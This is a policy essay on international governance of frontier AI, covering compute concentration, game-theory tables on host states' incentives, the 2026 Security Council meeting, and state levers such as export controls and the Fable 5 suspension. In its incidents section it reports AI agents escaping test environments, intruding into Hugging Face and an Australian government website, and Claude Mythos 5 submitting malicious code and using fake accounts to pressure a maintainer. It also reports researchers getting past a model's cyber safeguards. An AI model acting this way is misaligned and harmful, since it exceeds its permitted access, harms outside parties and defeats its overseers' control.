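Some of the best public figures come from disclosures required by stock-market rules. Z.ai and MiniMax had to report their research spending when they listed in Hong Kong in January 2026, and Denain and Wu needed those documents to make their comparison. Anthropic's prospectus followed in October. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) found commitments to buy roughly $800 billion of compute, but only a brief mention of existential risk. Companies write these documents for investors, so the documents are a poor substitute for reports on what the models can do.

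### Will the concentration last?

At the frontier it probably will, for some years at least. At any fixed level of capability it probably won't.

The training compute of frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that rate, a developer with a twenty-fifth of the leader's compute can now do the training run that the leader did two years ago. If the growth continues, the developer will stay two years behind unless it increases its spending faster than the leader or finds better methods. Meanwhile, the leader's old model stops being exceptional. Epoch projected that around 30 notable models would be above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, and more than 200 by the start of 2030.

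The cost of running a model at a given level of performance has also fallen, by a factor of 9 to 900 a year depending on the level. This helps people who want to use existing capabilities more than it helps a company trying to train the next leading model. The leading companies also benefit from cheaper computing, and so far they have responded by buying more of it.

Followers can save money by learning from the leaders. They read published research, and sometimes it helps just to know that something is possible. They can also use distillation, training one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted more than 13 million exchanges from Claude for this purpose.

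Denain and Wu looked for signs of this in the companies' accounts. A follower that can skip the experiments should spend a larger share of its research compute on final training runs. MiniMax spent 23%, compared with OpenAI's 10%, but Z.ai spent only 12%. Most of MiniMax's lead also disappears without its video models, whose training cost is very uncertain. With only three companies to compare, Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive. Distillation also needs a better model to copy, so it can bring a follower close to the leader but is unlikely to be enough to overtake it.

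Chinese developers seem to have closed more of the gap than their hardware would suggest. If national shares of compute are a crude guide, a sevenfold disadvantage should put them about 15 months behind. Yet in October 2026, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 trailed the best closed models in cybersecurity by only six to seven months, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

State funding could bring in new developers. Aramco's model, trained with about 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, suggests that a rich state-owned company can fund a second-tier model, though Grok 4 used about 45 times as much compute. In China, government funds have invested an estimated $184 billion in AI firms since 2000, Quartz reports, while private investment in 2025 was $12.4 billion.

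Chips constrain China more than money does, partly because of American export controls. Epoch AI expects Huawei, the main Chinese alternative to Nvidia, to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory chips. Its data centre in Inner Mongolia has about 7% of the computing capacity of SpaceX's largest. Huawei hopes to make up for weaker manufacturing by stacking circuits vertically, but Epoch does not expect the first AI chip built this way until 2030.

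The leaders could also run short of money. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) notes that the largest developers plan infrastructure costing far more than their current profits, and potentially more than they can raise themselves. Its study of Anthropic concluded that finance was unlikely to be the immediate obstacle. But in June the five big cloud companies were on course, by the third quarter of 2026, to spend more on capital projects than their businesses brought in. If investors lost patience, the largest training runs would grow more slowly and trailing companies would find it easier to catch up.

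## Why make foundation models a priority for international policy?

In early 2023, a few months after the launch of ChatGPT, the United Nations was collecting proposals for its Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital technology that all 193 member states adopted the following year. The Simon Institute, a think tank, submitted *The Global Digital Compact and Foundation Models*, which urged the UN to concentrate on foundation models. The institute argued that more computing power gives a model new abilities, that nobody can predict which ones, and that even the engineers cannot explain how the model reaches its conclusions. It also argued that any single country would find it hard to regulate the handful of large corporations that had been doing the frontier work for a decade.

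Hausenloy and Dennis (2023) went further in *Towards a UN Role in Governing Foundation Artificial Intelligence Models*, a United Nations University working paper, and wanted these models to be "the central focus of the UN's AI governance efforts". Anyone who has a copy of a trained model can send it cheaply to any computer in any country, and a model that was at the frontier a year ago is soon widely available. Commercial and military rewards also tempt developers to compromise on safety. Hausenloy and Dennis feared a tragedy of the commons, in which each party acts in its own interest and together they ruin something they all need.

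They thought the UN should build agreement on norms and give weaker countries a voice, but not police the technology, because the UN lacked the expertise. They also saw the dominance of a few American companies as an obstacle, since it limits what the UN can do. Advocates now tend to present the small number of developers as an advantage. Both views are reasonable, because having few developers makes negotiation easier but leaves everyone else with less influence over them.

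The argument today has four steps. Harm from foundation models crosses borders. Host states, where frontier developers are based, bear only part of that harm, so they have too little reason to prevent it. Competition rewards developers and governments for hurrying. The developers and host states are still few enough to reach an agreement.

### What the host state gains and the others lose

In a hypothetical world of ten states, one hosts a frontier developer. Lax rules bring the host a benefit of 10 in investment, tax and influence. They also create an expected harm of 30, such as a 1% chance of a disaster that does 3,000 in damage. The harm falls evenly on all ten states, so each expects to lose 3.

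host state: 10 − 3 = +7

each of the other nine: −3

world: 10 − 30 = −20

Even a competent, careful and honest government would keep lax rules if it cared only about its own citizens, and better information about the risk would not change its decision.

The result depends on the numbers, though, and fairly small changes can reverse it.

| Change to the example | Host state | World |
|---|---|---|
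| No change | +7 | −20 |
| The host bears 40% of the harm | −2 | −20 |
| Expected harm is 8 | +9.2 | +2 |
| Expected harm is 200 | −10 | −190 |
| Each other state also gains 3 from the lax rules | +7 | +7 |

A host that bears more than a third of the harm has its own reasons to tighten the rules. A host could easily bear that much, since a rich country with many computers has a lot to lose from a cyberattack. Whether the host's interest conflicts with the world's also depends on the size of the expected harm. With ten equal states, the two conflict only if expected harm is between 10 and 100, because below 10 the lax rules are worth having and above 100 the host loses as well.

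That is a slight problem for arguments based on the worst outcomes. A state that expected its own developers to cause a global catastrophe would not need a treaty to act. A state that did nothing would probably either think the catastrophe unlikely or fear that a rival would go ahead anyway.

Benefits cross borders as well. If each of the other nine states gains more than about 2.2 from cheaper or better models, the world has a net gain under the lax rules. The example also assumes that the other states cannot make the host pay for the damage. If they could, the host would owe them 27 and would soon change its rules.

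The other nine states could also pay the host to be careful. Suppose strict rules would remove all the harm, but also the host's whole benefit of 10. If each of the other states paid the host 1, the host would have 9 instead of 7, and the others would each lose 1 instead of 3. All ten would be better off. But each of the nine would do better by letting the other eight pay, so the bargain may fail.

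### Two hosts in a race

A second problem appears with two host states. Suppose each host gains 10 from lax rules, as before, but 8 of the 10 comes from the other host, whose customers and investors move. Each lax host still causes 30 in harm, or 3 per state. Each cell lists A's result first, then B's.

| | B is strict | B is lax |
|---|---|---|
| **A is strict** | 0, 0 | −11, +7 |
| **A is lax** | +7, −11 | −4, −4 |

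A does better by being lax no matter what B does, and the same is true of B. They each end up at −4 when they could both have had 0. Here the two hosts have a selfish reason to make a deal, even if they care nothing for the other eight states.

They have no such reason if neither gains at the other's expense. Each would then get 10 − 6 = +4 when both are lax, which is better than 0, and the other eight states would lose 6 each. So whether the United States and China could settle this between themselves depends a good deal on how much business and power each thinks it is taking from the other.

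There is some direct evidence that competition rewards haste. *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026) reproduces part of a New York Times report about two OpenAI employees who told executives that the company was not monitoring its newest models properly during testing. The executives replied that the tests had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time. The report concerns one company and two unnamed employees, but the executives responded as one would expect if competition rewards haste.

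Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has called on developers to "pace the frontier", or slow development until safety work and independent oversight catch up. *Can the United Nations Help Slow the AI Race?* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) reports that Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind have backed the idea but have not helped work out the details.

Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, does not accept that the companies are trapped. In September he said, "They've told us they would slow down if they could. They can" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk*). He is right that each player in the table above is free to choose the strict row, but a company that did so alone would be worse off. This is why the argument is for an agreement rather than an appeal to conscience.

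The chance to reach an international agreement may not last. Open-weight models are commonly estimated to follow three to six months behind the frontier (Perrigo, 2026, *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*). An agreement among today's AI leaders would cover the newest capabilities but do much less about those that others have already copied.

### When models reached real systems

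Until 2026, the argument relied mostly on forecasts. In the summer of 2026, several developers and one government institute found that their models had got into, or interfered with, real systems belonging to other people.

The most serious case involved two American companies. In July, OpenAI agents escaped the closed environment where the company was testing them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. Stanciuc reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 actions by the agents over five days. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not know about it for several days. In *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach*, Constantin (2026) reports that the company had seen models escaping from the test environment in late May and had let the evaluation continue.

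OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* attributes the intrusion mainly to a very capable model that OpenAI used only for internal research. The models had resorted to unintended strategies to solve hard tasks. The intrusion remains the most severe activity of this kind that OpenAI has found.

American courts and agencies clearly had authority here, since attacker and victim were both American. But Hugging Face, the victim, did not sue; its chief executive, Clément Delangue, instead asked OpenAI for complete records of what the models had done and for $100 million worth of computing power, according to TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* (2026). European regulators were in a weaker position. Constantin doubts that the AI Act covers the model OpenAI blames, because the Act exempts models used only for research.

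The Australian case fits the argument much better, although it did far less damage. On 18 June an OpenAI agent got into a government website that publishes statistics on health spending and drug subsidies. OpenAI told the government 84 days later, on 10 September, by emailing a department's generic address. Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026) reports that Australian officials were not confident they knew what the agent had been doing until OpenAI gave them a technical briefing on 22 September. The agent had not reached any personal information. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese assumed that it had been doing commercial research into spending on medicines, so this was perhaps not a test.

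After the incident, Australia closed the portal, moved the data and opened an inquiry, which will consider whether OpenAI could face criminal charges and why Australia's own security agencies noticed nothing. But the government had no say in how OpenAI, an American company, supervised its agents, and it depended on the company to learn that anything had happened. The case is evidence of how damage crosses a border, but the harm was too small for it to be much evidence of how large the damage might be.

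Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models reached other organisations' systems during similar tests. It had told the models they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. The company judged that the models had discounted signs that their surroundings were real.

In another case, the tester was a government body, the UK AI Security Institute. In July it was testing Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, with internet access on and the model's cyber safeguards off, when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The institute reported in October that no harm had resulted. Britain had what Australia lacked, including access to the model and control of the test, but the model still affected an outsider. Any international rule on testing would have to bind governments that test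 models as well as developers.

### The Security Council meeting of 23 September 2026

These incidents led the UN Security Council to focus its meeting of 23 September 2026 on safety risks from increasingly capable AI systems. The risks included loss of control, in which a system acts against its operators' intentions and they cannot reliably stop or correct it. Britain had held the Council's first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, and the United States and South Korea had each organised one since, but none had focused on these risks.

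France held the presidency of the UN Security Council and had to explain why AI was a matter for a body that deals with international peace and security. It argued that AI puts dangerous expertise in cyberattacks, biology and chemistry within reach of more people, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026). France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted states to write common rules within the UN and set up a global system of governance, according to 尚 and 谭's *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对* (2026).

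Bengio told the ambassadors that AI agents had done things that would be crimes if a person did them. He acknowledged that many people suspect the companies' warnings are marketing, but said independent experts had confirmed the behaviour. He named three threats that no country could contain alone: catastrophic misuse, concentration of power and loss of control. He wanted a licensing system for frontier AI, a common definition of an AI incident and a shared way to report incidents.

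The company heads broadly agreed that they should not be left to decide on their own. Altman said, "The most important decisions cannot be made by labs in San Francisco alone" (BNN Bloomberg, *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful*, 2026). He asked for common standards for measuring what models can do and for fast incident reporting. Amodei proposed starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and adding ways for states to check that others comply.

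Delangue, whose company had been the victim, drew a different lesson. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) reports his view that the greatest danger is the "asymmetry of powerful AI", between attackers and defenders, and between a few companies or countries and everyone else. He wanted developers to hand over full records of incidents, and he wanted more open-source AI so that the means of defence would not belong to a few. He also warned against letting fear and science fiction drive decisions. His company's business is sharing models, so he has an interest in promoting open-source AI, just as developers of closed models have an interest in opposing it.

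China's ambassador, Fu Cong, called the UN the main channel for governing AI and hoped for an early global framework with broad support, according to 东南网's *中方呼吁推动人工智能向上向善、造福人类* (2026). Much of his speech was about access to AI. He defended every country's right to choose its own suppliers, attacked exclusive "small circles" of states and said that AI must not become a game for rich countries and rich people. In November he told the Council that states should not overstretch the idea of national security or put up technological barriers, as Xinhua's *Humanity should use, govern emerging technologies in responsible manner* (2026) reports. American export controls on chips are an obvious target of these remarks, though he did not name them. China's support for global governance may therefore reflect opposition to those controls more than a willingness to bind DeepSeek or Alibaba.

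Russia objected to the venue. Its deputy representative, Alexander Repkin, said that Western states dominate the Council and would use it to protect their lead, while Africa, Asia and Latin America have few seats. RAPSI's *Запад принял узкокорыстный подход к ИИ в ущерб инклюзивности* (2026) reports that he instead proposed specialised forums, decisions by consensus, fair access for poorer countries, and human control in forms each state sets for itself. He also thought it counterproductive to discuss AI only as a risk.

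Speaking for the United States, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios said that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance" and that rapid progress in frontier AI was no reason to pause. This put the US position on who should set the rules closer to Russia's than to France's.

### The American case

The Trump administration is "highly skeptical of supranational bodies in the business of governance", Under Secretary of State Jacob Helberg said, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'*. Part of its objection is about who would write the rules. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the administration complained that international efforts had produced burdensome regulations and vague codes of conduct, and that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance.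 A body in which every state has a vote would let rival states help set rules for American companies while giving Americans little say over those states.

A vote in November 2026 makes this worry look reasonable. A General Assembly committee adopted a Russian draft resolution on governing AI, co-sponsored by Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua. According to Kommersant's *Зампостпреда при ООН* (2026), 79 countries voted for it, 57 voted against and 42 abstained. The text calls for respect for human rights throughout the life of an AI system, though not all of its sponsors are known for respecting them. Such General Assembly resolutions are not binding, and more countries voted against the draft or abstained than voted for it, but an American official could reasonably ask what a binding version would look like.

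The administration also thinks the benefits are larger than advocates of global rules assume. In June 2026 it launched a Declaration on AI Opportunity at a summit in Washington. Helberg said governments should approach AI "through the lens of opportunity", not restriction. He recommended what he called innovation sovereignty, in which a country contributes to the next breakthroughs through partnerships with other market economies instead of trying to build every layer of the technology at home (Prokerala, *US rejects global AI governance*, 2026). In the ten-state example, the administration's claim would be that the other nine states gain more than 2.2 each. If that is true, strict rules would make the world poorer, including the states they were meant to protect.

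The race supports the same conclusion. If A keeps an agreement and B secretly breaks it, A ends at −11, its worst result in the table. An honest state is therefore worse off with an agreement that nobody can check than with no agreement. Hausenloy and Dennis favoured international governance, but they found the institutions proposed in 2023 weak on enforcement and slow to adapt. The American position is that these weaknesses are a reason to rely on national governments, which have courts and inspectors and answer to voters.

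The administration does accept some oversight and some cooperation. Trump signed an executive order that asks companies to voluntarily show the government their models before public release, so that officials can look for cybersecurity and national security risks. Helberg saw potential benefits in working with other countries on cyber threats, physical infrastructure and deepfakes, and the United States has made a narrow deal with China on AI incidents.

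This is a strong case against letting a universal body make the rules, but a weaker answer to Australia's complaint. A voluntary review in Washington checks for risks to the United States, and it happens before public release, whereas the model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face was internal. Countries outside the review get no warning from it. The administration could address much of the complaint by requiring American developers to notify foreign victims promptly, which would not take a global institution.

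### What other governments might put first

AI came up in 128 of the 194 speeches in the General Assembly's debate in September 2026, but control of frontier models was only one of the AI issues raised. Many governments care at least as much about whether their people can use the best models, have computers to run them on and know how to adapt them. Russia's representative presented the November resolution as support for "technology for all", free from the dictates of a few states and corporations, and 79 countries voted for it.

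This order of priorities can be sensible for a poor country, which already has a shortage of doctors and faces only a probability of harm from the model. In the last row of the first table, each of the other states gains 3 from lax rules and expects to lose 3, so it has no reason to prefer strict ones. If the model can do the work of doctors or teachers a country lacks, that country gains a little more and will want the model sooner.

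The early advocates wanted both access and safety. The Simon Institute asked for scholarships to bring experts from low- and middle-income countries to leading AI centres, and Hausenloy and Dennis wanted ways to share the benefits. Both goals depend on the same few companies, which control who may use the most capable models and how carefully they are tested. Access and safety conflict mainly when a safety measure works by preventing people from using a model.

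Choosing who takes part also involves a trade-off. A deal between two host states and a dozen developers would be quick, but it would leave out the states that bear most of the harm (27 of the 30 in the example with one host). Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, points to civil aviation, where governments set up a UN agency in 1944 to replace a patchwork of national rules, and accident rates fell dramatically over time. But aviation had an advantage that AI lacks, because a state can refuse to let an unsafe aircraft land. Australia had no comparable chance to turn the agent away.

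Military AI also has a claim to priority, because people are already using it in wars. The Center on International Cooperation's *Aware but Unwired* lists algorithmic targeting, disinformation and cyber operations among the risks before the Security Council. Rules on foundation models would miss some military AI, because a system that only recognises targets is narrow AI, and its developer may be an army or a contractor that has never trained a general model.

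Military AI already has its own forum in Geneva, where government experts meet under the convention on inhumane weapons. In early September 2026 they agreed on a report with a working definition of lethal autonomous weapons, which Russia calls proof that the forum works. But Lenta.ru's *Переговоры по урегулированию ИИ в военной сфере* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that Russia and the United States had in effect blocked a legally binding agreement there and had passages on human control removed. Shifting attention from foundation models to weapons would not obviously produce more binding law, since two of the same governments oppose it there.

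Narrow systems such as sepsis detectors and hiring classifiers already harm people, possibly more people than any frontier model under test has. Someone who ranks problems by how many people they harm now should probably put narrow systems first in national policy.

Narrow AI products are a lower priority for international policy because the harm usually falls in the country that uses them. That country also receives the benefit, so it has good reason to write sensible rules, and its own courts and inspectors have authority over the hospital or employer using the product. Some governments, however, have no agency that could test a sepsis detector before buying it. These countries would probably benefit more from help with training inspectors than from an agreement about frontier models.

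## What levers do states have over the developers?

After an OpenAI agent got into its website, Australia could close the site but could not tell OpenAI how to supervise its agents. A state's influence over a frontier developer depends mostly on what the developer needs from it. Developers need chips, land, electricity, customers and a country to be based in, and a few states control far more of these than the rest.

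### Chips and the machines that make them

Governments have little hope of stopping data or algorithms at a border. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. An engineer can memorize a better training method and take it to another country. The owner of a copied dataset still has the original and may never notice the theft.

Chips are easier to track. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gave the first full explanation of why. Large clusters of chips are detectable, suppliers can refuse to sell to particular buyers, regulators can count chips and measure their speed, and very few companies can make them. For example, a training run of 10²⁶ operations needs about 47,000 chips for 100 days. OpenAI's reported power use and estimated stock of chips imply about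 1.1 kilowatts per chip, so this run would draw around 50 megawatts, a sixteenth of what San Diego uses and enough for a grid operator to notice. A customs officer could easily miss a few hundred smuggled chips, so tracking works much better for large clusters than for small numbers of chips.

States along the chip supply chain can restrict developers' access to advanced chips. These states include the United States, home of Nvidia; Taiwan, home of TSMC; and the Netherlands, home of ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits. In October 2022 the United States began requiring licences to sell advanced AI chips and chip-making equipment to China. It also claims authority over some chips made abroad with American technology, so its rules can apply to factories in Taiwan.

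The United States has since both tightened and loosened its export controls. The Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule capped chip exports country by country and put model weights on the control list, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the government received a quarter of the revenue. S&P Global (2026) reported that by July 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, had added nobody to its export blacklist since the previous October, the longest gap since 2008. BIS was also asking Congress to raise its enforcement budget from $122 million to $301 million, so it seems to have preferred better enforcement of existing rules to new ones. Its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told a House committee he did not think more regulation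 "equates to more national security".

Export controls on chips have held back China's computing power more than its models, which are still only months behind the best. A company that cannot import chips can rent them in a third country and use them over the internet. In January 2026, the US House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would bring such remote use under export law.

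Chip controls are also poorly suited to making AI safer, because they are meant to hold back a rival and don't make American developers test their models more carefully. In principle, the Netherlands or Taiwan could attach safety conditions to what they sell. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, Leicht agrees that countries in the chip supply chain have real leverage, but thinks using it to halt AI development "would be economically suicidal".

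### The order of 12 June 2026

A developer has to obey the courts and agencies of the state it is based in. That state can tax the company, inspect it, require it to have a licence or even take it over. China has this power over DeepSeek and Alibaba, and the United States has it over OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. In June 2026 the American government's use of this power took two of the world's most capable models offline everywhere.

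Anthropic had just released Claude Fable 5 for general use and a restricted counterpart, Claude Mythos 5. Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing, reportedly got Fable to do cybersecurity work that its safeguards should have blocked. Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department on 12 June. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* describes an order to cut off access for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including the company's foreign employees.

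The letter was an "is informed" letter, which BIS can use to tell a single company, privately and with immediate effect, that it now needs a licence for a particular export. BIS had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

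American users lost access too, although the order did not mention them. The order applied to foreigners in the United States, such as a French student in Boston, as well as those abroad, so blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time and, by one report, had as little as ninety minutes to comply, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

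The two sides disagreed sharply about the danger. David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, said that the method made a cyber weapon usable and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said the tester had found a handful of minor vulnerabilities that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders backed the company on this point in an open letter, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The government did not publish its evidence. After a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised concerns with the White House, Kessler told Congress that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call".

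The US Commerce Department lifted the export controls on 30 June after reviewing the national security concerns (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Access returned on 1 July (Anthropic, 2026, *Redeploying Fable 5*). The models had been offline for nineteen days. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks proactively, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 remained limited to approved American organisations.

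### Whether using a model counts as an export

The legal basis was weak. The letter cited section 744.22 of the export regulations, which concerns military-intelligence users in countries including Russia, China and Venezuela. It did not explain what such users could do with Fable 5, or why a rule about those countries should apply to every foreigner. It also cited a law that allows interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security.

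Whether anyone had exported anything is a harder question. American law treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. Giving a foreigner a copy of the weights would probably count as an export, but an ordinary user only types questions and reads answers, without ever receiving the weights.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds little support for calling this a release. BIS has treated cloud computing as a service outside the rules, and said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release of it. The government could reply that access is enough for a foreign rival to distil the model. But the rules on release inside the country already exclude object code, the machine-readable form of a program, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. By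 the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make every answer an export. Commerce can point out that rivals have distilled Anthropic's models on a large scale, but it would still need a rule that covers the practice.

Rozenshtein considers another theory, that some of a model's answers are themselves controlled technology because they contain information needed to build things like cyberattack tools. This would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking the whole model only if Anthropic's filters could not catch them, which the two sides disputed. The letter also named the models, not their outputs. The House's remote access bill suggests that many members thought existing law did not cover foreigners using American software over the internet.

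A company called Legion Legaltech sued on 23 June, a week before the government lifted the order. By then the legal doubts about the order had made no practical difference, because Anthropic had complied within hours. A developer that needs contracts, permits and goodwill from its government may well obey an order it could defeat in court.

Anthropic did not object to the power itself. Days before the letter arrived, Amodei had proposed letting the government block a model if outside assessors found its risks unacceptable, with safeguards against political favouritism. The Atlantic Council wants Congress to require a written finding of broad, ongoing harm, sent to congressional committees within 48 hours, and to make emergency orders expire after thirty days unless renewed. The written finding would probably matter more, because the June order lasted eighteen days and a thirty-day limit would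 not have shortened it.

### How allies reacted

Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology sovereignty, called the cut-off "another wake-up call". Kerry (2026), in *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes*, compares it with the Snowden leaks of 2013, when he was acting commerce secretary. President Obama tried to reassure Americans that the surveillance did not apply to them, which alarmed people elsewhere. European customers looked for alternatives to American technology, and the EU's highest court later struck down two successive arrangements for sending personal data to the United States.

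Kerry also counts some 46 countries with about 135 publicly funded projects for "sovereign AI", meaning AI that a country controls itself. Many must have started before June, so they show that the worry was already widespread before the order. Foreign diplomats had complained to him earlier in the year, when Anthropic gave first access to Mythos only to American organisations. Leicht reports in *Beware the Permanent Periphery* that Anthropic then wanted to widen access and Washington intervened, citing security and a shortage of computing power. A small group of American firms got a head start of about two months.

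The episode shows that a host state can take a model away from the whole world in an evening. No other government could have done so, and none could have kept the model running in its own hospitals or ministries. The conditions for lifting the order also went some way toward regulating how Anthropic trains or tests its models, which the order itself did not do. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they ignore the supposedly voluntary review of new models.

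This power has drawbacks for the state that uses it. The administration wants other countries to buy American AI, but buyers now have a reason to keep a second supplier. Rozenshtein also points out that barring foreign employees can exclude some of the researchers needed to fix the problem. And the power works only while the developer runs the model on computers it controls, since nobody can recall weights that others have already downloaded.

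### Access to a large market

States without a frontier developer can still set conditions for selling to their people. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a general-purpose model on the European market, wherever the company is based, as the law firm Slaughter and May explains. The EU can fine a company that breaks the rules and, in the end, restrict its access to the market. States with larger markets have more leverage, since a developer would be reluctant to leave the EU but might leave a small country over a fairly minor rule.

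European rules sometimes spread well beyond Europe, which the legal scholar Anu Bradford named the Brussels effect. Companies may follow a European rule everywhere because making one version of a product costs less than making two, or other governments may copy the rule. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) tentatively concluded that both were likely for parts of the proposed AI Act. They particularly expected companies to apply the rules on high-risk systems outside Europe, but the draft at the time had almost nothing on general models.

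Researchers disagree about whether developers will follow EU rules for general-purpose models outside Europe. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* sets out both sides. Christoph (2026) argues that the comparison with GDPR, the EU's privacy law, is misleading. GDPR forced companies to rebuild the systems that store and process personal data, and they then had no reason to maintain a weaker set for other countries. A model developer can sell the same model everywhere and file full risk assessments and disclosures only in Europe, because a second set of documents costs little compared with the model. Iradukunda (2025) argues the opposite, that the safety measures in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models act on the model itself, and that companies that sign the code will apply it everywhere because making a separate model for each market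 would be expensive.

Suppose a separate European version would cost €40 million a year to train, test and run. If a safeguard required in Europe would reduce the developer's sales elsewhere by €10 million a year, putting it in every copy is cheaper. If it would reduce them by €100 million, the developer will make two versions. Separate paperwork for Europe costs almost nothing, so the developer has no financial reason to extend a paperwork requirement beyond Europe.

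The two sides are therefore partly discussing different duties. Christoph is probably right about documents, though he makes an exception for frontier models, which the rules may eventually require developers to change. Iradukunda's argument is strongest for changes made in training. It is weaker for filters between the model and the user, because a developer can switch those on for one region only. Testing falls in between, because a developer that tests for dangerous abilities before its European launch has the result wherever it operates, but European law cannot make it act on that result in Texas. The obvious way to settle the matter would be to compare how the same model behaves for European and American users.

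Few governments have copied the EU AI Act so far. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* finds that Peru is the clearest imitator and that Canada and Brazil are drafting similar frameworks. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* adds that Kenya, Nigeria and Chile have drafted bills with binding duties for developers, but that neither these bills nor Brazil's had passed by July 2026. Crum (2025), in *Brussels effect or experimentalism?*, concludes that the Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance, in which jurisdictions try out rules and learn from one another, than like one regulator setting the standard.

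Europe may have more success by making compliance the easiest option for companies, as Tech Policy Press' *The EU's Real AI Leverage* suggests. For example, if other countries accepted a safety evaluation done for the EU, a developer could do the work once and would have a commercial reason to do it the European way. The US government would also find this approach harder to attack as foreign interference.

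### Public procurement

Governments buy AI for tax offices, courts, hospitals and armies, and they can set conditions on those purchases without passing a law. Japan's 2026 guideline on buying generative AI specifies what evidence a supplier must provide. Such conditions apply wherever the developer is based, so a country with no frontier company can use them as easily as the United States can.

The United States has used procurement more aggressively. Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to LBC's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US government orders limiting foreign access*. In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled the company a supply-chain risk, a designation it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the June export order as proof he had been right, which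 is partly why some people saw it as retaliation. But Anthropic challenged the label in court instead of complying, and it could do so because most of the money in AI is private. Procurement works best on companies that depend on public contracts, which frontier developers mostly do not.

Governments could get more by buying together. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* proposes binding, reciprocal procurement among middle powers, which would give new AI companies guaranteed customers and revenue they could borrow against. But Leicht thinks a country that makes its public sector buy weaker domestic models will have to protect more and more of its economy from foreign competitors that use better ones. He writes that rules favoring domestic models already exist in large parts of Europe and East Asia. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance* found none among the instruments it examined, but it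 was looking for safety provisions and could easily have missed a preference written into general purchasing law.

### Liability

Courts can make a developer pay for harm it causes, even if no regulator brings a case. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a class action by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. That is several times the price of a large training run, so developers have reason to take liability seriously.

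Liability works less well for the largest harms, because a company cannot pay more than it has. In the earlier example, a disaster has a 1% chance of happening and would do 3,000 in damage. Suppose the developer gains 10 by skipping precautions and has assets of 600.

expected harm: 1% × 3,000 = 30

expected payment: 1% × 600 = 6

The developer expects to lose 6 and gain 10 by skipping them, so it does. The threat of a lawsuit would change its decision only if it had assets of more than 1,000. Compulsory insurance could help, because an insurer covering the full damage would charge about 30. But insurers would first have to estimate the probability, and they have very little experience to base an estimate on.

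Court judgments are also harder to enforce across borders. An Australian court can rule against an American developer, but if the company has no assets in Australia, the winner has to ask an American court to enforce the judgment. The victim also has to discover the harm and prove who caused it, and the records are usually on the developer's computers.

### Sites and electricity

States and local authorities decide who may build a data centre and connect it to the grid. In 2022, for example, Ireland's grid operator in effect stopped accepting new data centres around Dublin. Its concern was the electricity supply, not AI safety, but a government could similarly attach safety conditions to a grid connection.

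Before construction, the developer has the stronger bargaining position because other places want the investment. Once the site is running, the government gains bargaining power, because a one-gigawatt data centre costs around $38 billion and cannot be moved. A government that took advantage of this would probably not attract a second data centre.

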